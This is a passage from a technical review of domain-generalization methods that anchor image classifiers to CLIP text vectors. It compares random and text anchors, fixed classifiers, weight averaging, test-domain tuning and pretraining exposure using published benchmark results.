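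On DomainNet, however, which has 345 classes, random anchors reached only 36.4%, while text anchors reached 58.3%. This gap is the study's strongest evidence that the meaning of the text matters. It also qualifies the earlier finding that most of the improvement comes from the compactness loss, which uses no text. With text anchors, the classification loss alone gave 35.5%, so the compactness loss seems to help little on DomainNet unless the anchors are meaningful.

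I would not read the whole 22-point gap as the value of meaning, though.

The network with random anchors scored 36.4%, below the 41.2% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured for ordinary training on the same type of network. This suggests that it had not learned the task properly even in the training domains. The temperature could be one reason. Random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly at right angles, so a picture exactly at its anchor has a cosine of 1 with the right class and about 0 with the others. If text anchors have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, that difference is only 0.2. At the same temperature, the gap between scores would then be five times as large with random anchors, and Lyou and colleagues don't mention adjusting the temperature.

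### Fixed classifiers without text

Older research on fixed classifiers also suggests that a large number of classes is not enough to make random targets fail. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018), in *Fix your classifier*, replaced the last layer of image networks with random vectors at right angles to each other and never trained it. The probability of class k was

p(k) = exp(α · cos(z, qₖ) + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(α · cos(z, qⱼ) + bⱼ)

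where qₖ is the random vector for class k. This is CLIP's zero-shot rule with random anchors, except that the network learns the scale α (the inverse of the temperature) and a constant bₖ for each class.

| Network and dataset | Trained last layer | Fixed random last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
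| DenseNet-169, ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet, ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

ImageNet has nearly three times as many classes as DomainNet, including many similar breeds of dog, yet the random vectors lowered accuracy by at most half a point. Training was about as fast as with a trained last layer. This makes it more likely that the poor result on DomainNet depends on the particular losses and settings. However, Hoffer and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of pictures, and a network can learn arbitrary targets for photographs and still fail to apply them to sketches.

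Hoffer and colleagues found one task where meaning helped a lot. In a language model with a vocabulary of about 33,000 words, random vectors did poorly, while fixed word2vec vectors, which place related words close together, reached a perplexity of 81.2, much closer to the fully trained model's 74.1 (lower is better). They suspect that random targets are a handicap when classes are closely related. But they replaced the model's input vectors as well as its output layer, so the network also received random vectors as input, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of the targets.

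Other researchers space the fixed vectors as evenly as possible. *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022) defines this arrangement for K classes by a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between every pair. The vectors are about 100 degrees apart for the seven classes of PACS, and almost exactly at right angles for 345 classes. Ordinary networks approach the same arrangement if they are trained long enough on balanced data, and the features of each class shrink towards a single point. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) reports that fixing the last layer this way gives the same test accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 as training it. In *Regular Polytope Networks* (2021), widely spaced fixed vectors also make the features gather more closely around them during training, which is the purpose of the compactness loss.

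These experiments show that fixing the targets does little harm, but none of them involves a new domain, so they don't show that it makes a classifier robust. One result hints that it might help with wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, Hoffer and colleagues' fixed classifier had a considerably higher training error than the trained one but the same validation accuracy. They suggest that the network could no longer fit a difficult picture simply by making its feature vector longer. A mislabelled picture is difficult in the same way, but they didn't test any.

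### Why random anchors do so much damage in A3W

In A3W, which weights each image by its closeness to a text anchor, random anchors perform far worse than no anchors. Dai and colleagues also tried shuffled anchors, in which each class gets another class's text vector. The table shows accuracy with 25% of the labels wrong.

| Training | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | SVIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3W with text anchors | 82.1 | 76.1 | 65.2 | 93.9 |
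| A3W without anchor alignment | 80.7 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 91.7 |
| A3W with shuffled anchors | 77.2 | 65.6 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| A3W with random anchors | 73.5 | 47.5 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| ERM | 74.5 | 71.9 | 54.9 | 77.9 |

On VLCS, random anchors lower accuracy by 28.6 points, while removing the alignment lowers it by 0.6. Dai and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the lack of a reliable external reference, but the version without alignment also has no such reference in its loss, and it does almost as well as the full method. The controls show that bad anchors can do harm, but the small differences between the first two rows are a better guide to how much good anchors help.

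The two methods' designs probably explain why their random anchors behave so differently. In the bottleneck method, every picture counts equally, the labels are used as supplied, and one mapper shared by all classes learns throughout training. On OfficeHome, the mapper trains alone for the first 1,000 steps, so it can adapt to any anchors before the image network starts to change. In A3W, the anchors also determine how much each picture counts, a quarter of the labels are wrong, and Dai and colleagues say they update the projections only about ten times during the run.

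Losing the filter for wrong labels can't fully explain the result with random anchors, because A3W with equal weights still scores 79.7% on PACS and 74.2% on VLCS. Random anchors must make the weights actively misleading. This could happen if the projections fit some classes better than others. Suppose the projection for "dog" brings its pictures to a cosine of 0.8 with their anchor, while the one for "chair" reaches only 0.2. At A3W's usual setting of s = 10, each dog then counts about 400 times as much as each chair, and the network practically stops training on chairs. The weights also multiply the alignment loss, so the projection for "chair" would get too little training to catch up.

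This is an inference from the formulas, since Dai and colleagues don't report the weights. It would fit the large drops in accuracy on VLCS and SVIRO, which have only five or seven classes, so neglecting one or two would greatly reduce accuracy. It might also explain why shuffled anchors usually reduce accuracy less than random ones. Dai and colleagues use the anchors to initialise the projections. If they shuffled or replaced the anchors after that step, a projection aimed at the text for "dog" would still start fairly close to the text for "chair", but at right angles to a random vector. Running A3W with random anchors and equal weights would show whether the targets or the weights cause the drop in accuracy.

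### Weight averaging

Averaging a network's weights over training takes little extra compute and needs no text. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) starts the average when the loss on held-out pictures from the training domains first stops falling, adds the weights after every step, and stops when that loss clearly rises again. This raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy across the five standard datasets from 63.3% to 66.9%, with gains ranging from 1.6 points on VLCS to 5.6 on DomainNet.

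Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Ensemble of Averages* that a plain average of a network's weights from near the start of training to the end works almost as well. It raised accuracy from 64.0% to 66.5% with the same type of network, and combining the predictions of several averaged networks gave 68.0%. RISE and VL2V, which both learn from CLIP's text and images, reach 68.3% on these datasets. Combining several networks trained without text therefore comes within 0.3 points of both methods, though it requires training and running more than one network.

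The gain was larger for a bigger network with more pretraining: averaging alone raised RegNetY-16GF from 70.6% to 75.6%. Averaging may therefore help methods that start from CLIP more than the ResNet-50 results suggest.

Arpit and colleagues explain the effect by treating the averaged network as an approximate ensemble. Write θ̄ for the average of the weights θ₁, …, θ_T. For a small difference, the output of each network is roughly

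f(θₜ) ≈ f(θ̄) + (θₜ − θ̄) · ∇f(θ̄)

The differences θₜ − θ̄ add up to zero, so the second term disappears in the average over all T networks, leaving the output of the averaged network. An ensemble cancels out some of its members' random errors. Cha and colleagues instead argue that averaging finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights or the data do little harm. Neither explanation involves misleading cues, and averaging also helps without domain shift. When Arpit and colleagues trained and tested on the same mix of OfficeHome domains, averaging raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%.

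Several text-based methods show smaller gains against an averaged baseline. RISE and VL2V lose roughly half of their lead over ordinary training, and CAR-FT loses most of its gain on the shifted ImageNet sets. Averaging accounts for about half of CLIPood's gain on DomainNet. By contrast, *SelfReg* (2021), which does not use text, leaves averaging out of its main comparison for fairness and tests it separately.

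A3W always predicts with an averaged network, and there is no ablation. The 2025 preprint by Dai and colleagues calls this network an exponential moving average, but the update in the paper is

θ̄ ← (n · θ̄ + θ) / (n + 1)

where n counts the updates so far. This gives every set of weights the same influence, so it is the same plain average that Arpit and colleagues use. The baselines come from standard implementations, apparently without it.

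| Gain over ERM | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, clean labels | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| A3W without anchor alignment, 25% wrong labels | 6.2 | 3.6 | 10.2 |

The datasets are in the same order in both rows. If averaging helps as much with wrong labels as with clean ones, it would explain a third to a half of A3W's gain without the alignment. Averaging could explain more if it also slows the memorising of wrong labels, but the published results don't settle this.

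Averaging can't explain the bottleneck method's results. Lyou and colleagues don't mention using averaging, and their method reaches 75.4% with a ResNet-50, 7.4 points above the ensemble of averaged networks.

### Tuning on the test domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a method's settings:

- Hold back some pictures from every training domain and keep the settings that do best on them.
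- Leave out one whole training domain at a time, test on it, and keep the settings with the best average.
- Hold back some pictures from the test domain itself.

Selecting models on held-out images from the training domains can favour those that rely on spurious cues, because the held-out images contain the same cues. A bird classifier that relies on the background can score higher on these images than one that recognises the bird. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this selection problem is a major reason why methods do worse under DomainBed's rules than in their own papers.

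Tuning a method on images from the test domain can greatly raise its accuracy, because those images reveal when it relies on a misleading cue. On handwritten digits whose colour is such a cue, IRM scored 51.8% when tuned on the training domains and 70.2% when tuned on the test domain. Ordinary training rose only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Comparing one method tuned on the test domain with another tuned on the training domains can therefore be badly misleading.

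Dai and colleagues tuned A3W on 20% of the test domain. They followed DomainBed's limits for this option, with 20 combinations of settings and no early stopping. On PACS, they therefore chose the settings using an average of about 500 correctly labelled pictures from a supposedly unseen domain, while a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In practice, someone who had those pictures could add them to the training set.

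Choosing models on the test domain probably doesn't explain A3W's lead over its baselines, because Dai and colleagues say they used the same procedure as Qiao and Low, who supplied most of the baseline scores. It may also have little effect on the scores. With clean labels, it raised the scores of ordinary training by 1.4 points on PACS and 0.4 on VLCS and DomainNet, and lowered them by 0.4 on OfficeHome. Most of the two-point average gain in DomainBed came from the coloured digits and TerraIncognita, which Dai and colleagues didn't use. The bigger risk is in comparing A3W's scores with those of methods that other groups tuned on the training domains.

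Lyou and colleagues chose their method's settings on the training domains and retuned only the rival methods for each test domain, so tuning is unlikely to explain their method's lead.

The DomainBed results are a reason to be cautious about any large gain, however the researchers chose the settings. The best of the eight other methods beat ordinary training by 0.2 points with the first option, 0.9 with the second and 0.5 with the third. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinary training also beat the best published results of the time, by 1.2 points on PACS and 2.0 on OfficeHome, which they credit to a larger network, stronger image distortions and careful tuning. Some earlier methods had apparently looked good because their baselines were weak.

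### Test styles in the pretraining data

A domain counts as unseen in these tests if it is missing from the task's training set, but it may still have appeared in pretraining. CLIP was trained on 400 million web images, which very probably include sketches, cartoons and paintings of dogs. A network that starts from CLIP's image encoder, or learns from it as RISE and VL2V do, could do well on sketches because the encoder already recognises them.

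*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* tests this idea by measuring the cosine similarity between each test picture and the text for its class before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, networks trained with current methods do much better on pictures with a high similarity than on those with a low one. The study concludes that these methods exploit what pretraining provides instead of learning new features. It proposes reporting results separately for high-similarity ("in-pretraining") and low-similarity ("out-of-pretraining") pictures.

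The names are stronger than the measurement supports. A low cosine similarity may mean that pretraining included few pictures of that kind, but it could also mean that the animal is small, dark or half hidden, which makes a picture hard for any network. A more direct test would be to retrain CLIP on web pictures without the test styles and then repeat the comparison with and without anchors. None of the anchor methods discussed here has been tested this way.

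Exposure is also a weaker explanation for A3W and the ResNet-50 version of the bottleneck method, which take only text vectors from CLIP. One vector per class can't carry what CLIP learned about sketches. Their image networks are pretrained on ImageNet, as are those of the baselines, so ImageNet pretraining should help both groups equally unless anchored training makes better use of it.

CLIPood, which starts from CLIP's image encoder, fits the exposure account fairly well. On DomainNet, its advantage over full fine-tuning was much smaller for quick drawings, which zero-shot CLIP recognises badly, than for infographics. The bottleneck method shows the opposite pattern across datasets. With CLIP's image encoder, it beat the linear probe by 1.3 points on PACS, where zero-shot CLIP scores 96.1%, and by 17.8 points on TerraIncognita, where zero-shot CLIP scores 34.4%. PACS leaves little room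 for improvement, which explains part of the difference. But a method that relied only on CLIP's existing match between pictures and names would not be expected to gain most where that match is poor.

Lyou and colleagues address possible exposure to similar domains during pretraining by starting from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels. They cite a warning in *Rethinking the evaluation protocol of domain generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) that networks pretrained with labels may already have seen such domains, and argue that this is less likely for DINOv2. The table gives the results with DINOv2.

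| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.6 | 95.8 | 84.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 |
| MIRO | 82.6 | 95.3 | 85.1 | 60.4 | 80.9 |
| CLIPood | 82.4 | 96.8 | 81.6 | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| RISE | 81.4 | 88.3 | 69.0 | 40.2 | 69.7 |
| VL2V | 83.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 61.6 | 81.3 |
| Text-anchored bottleneck | 87.9 | 97.7 | 90.2 | 63.6 | 84.9 |

The bottleneck method still beats the linear probe by 4.8 points, while MIRO, CLIPood and VL2V score within about a point of the probe and RISE scores 10.4 points below it. So the bottleneck method's gain doesn't depend on an image network that learned from captions or class labels. But the 142 million unlabeled pictures DINOv2 learned from could still include sketches and paintings. A linear classifier on its frozen features already scores 95.8% on PACS, compared with 86.2% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet,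 so DINOv2 evidently represents those styles well even without anchors.
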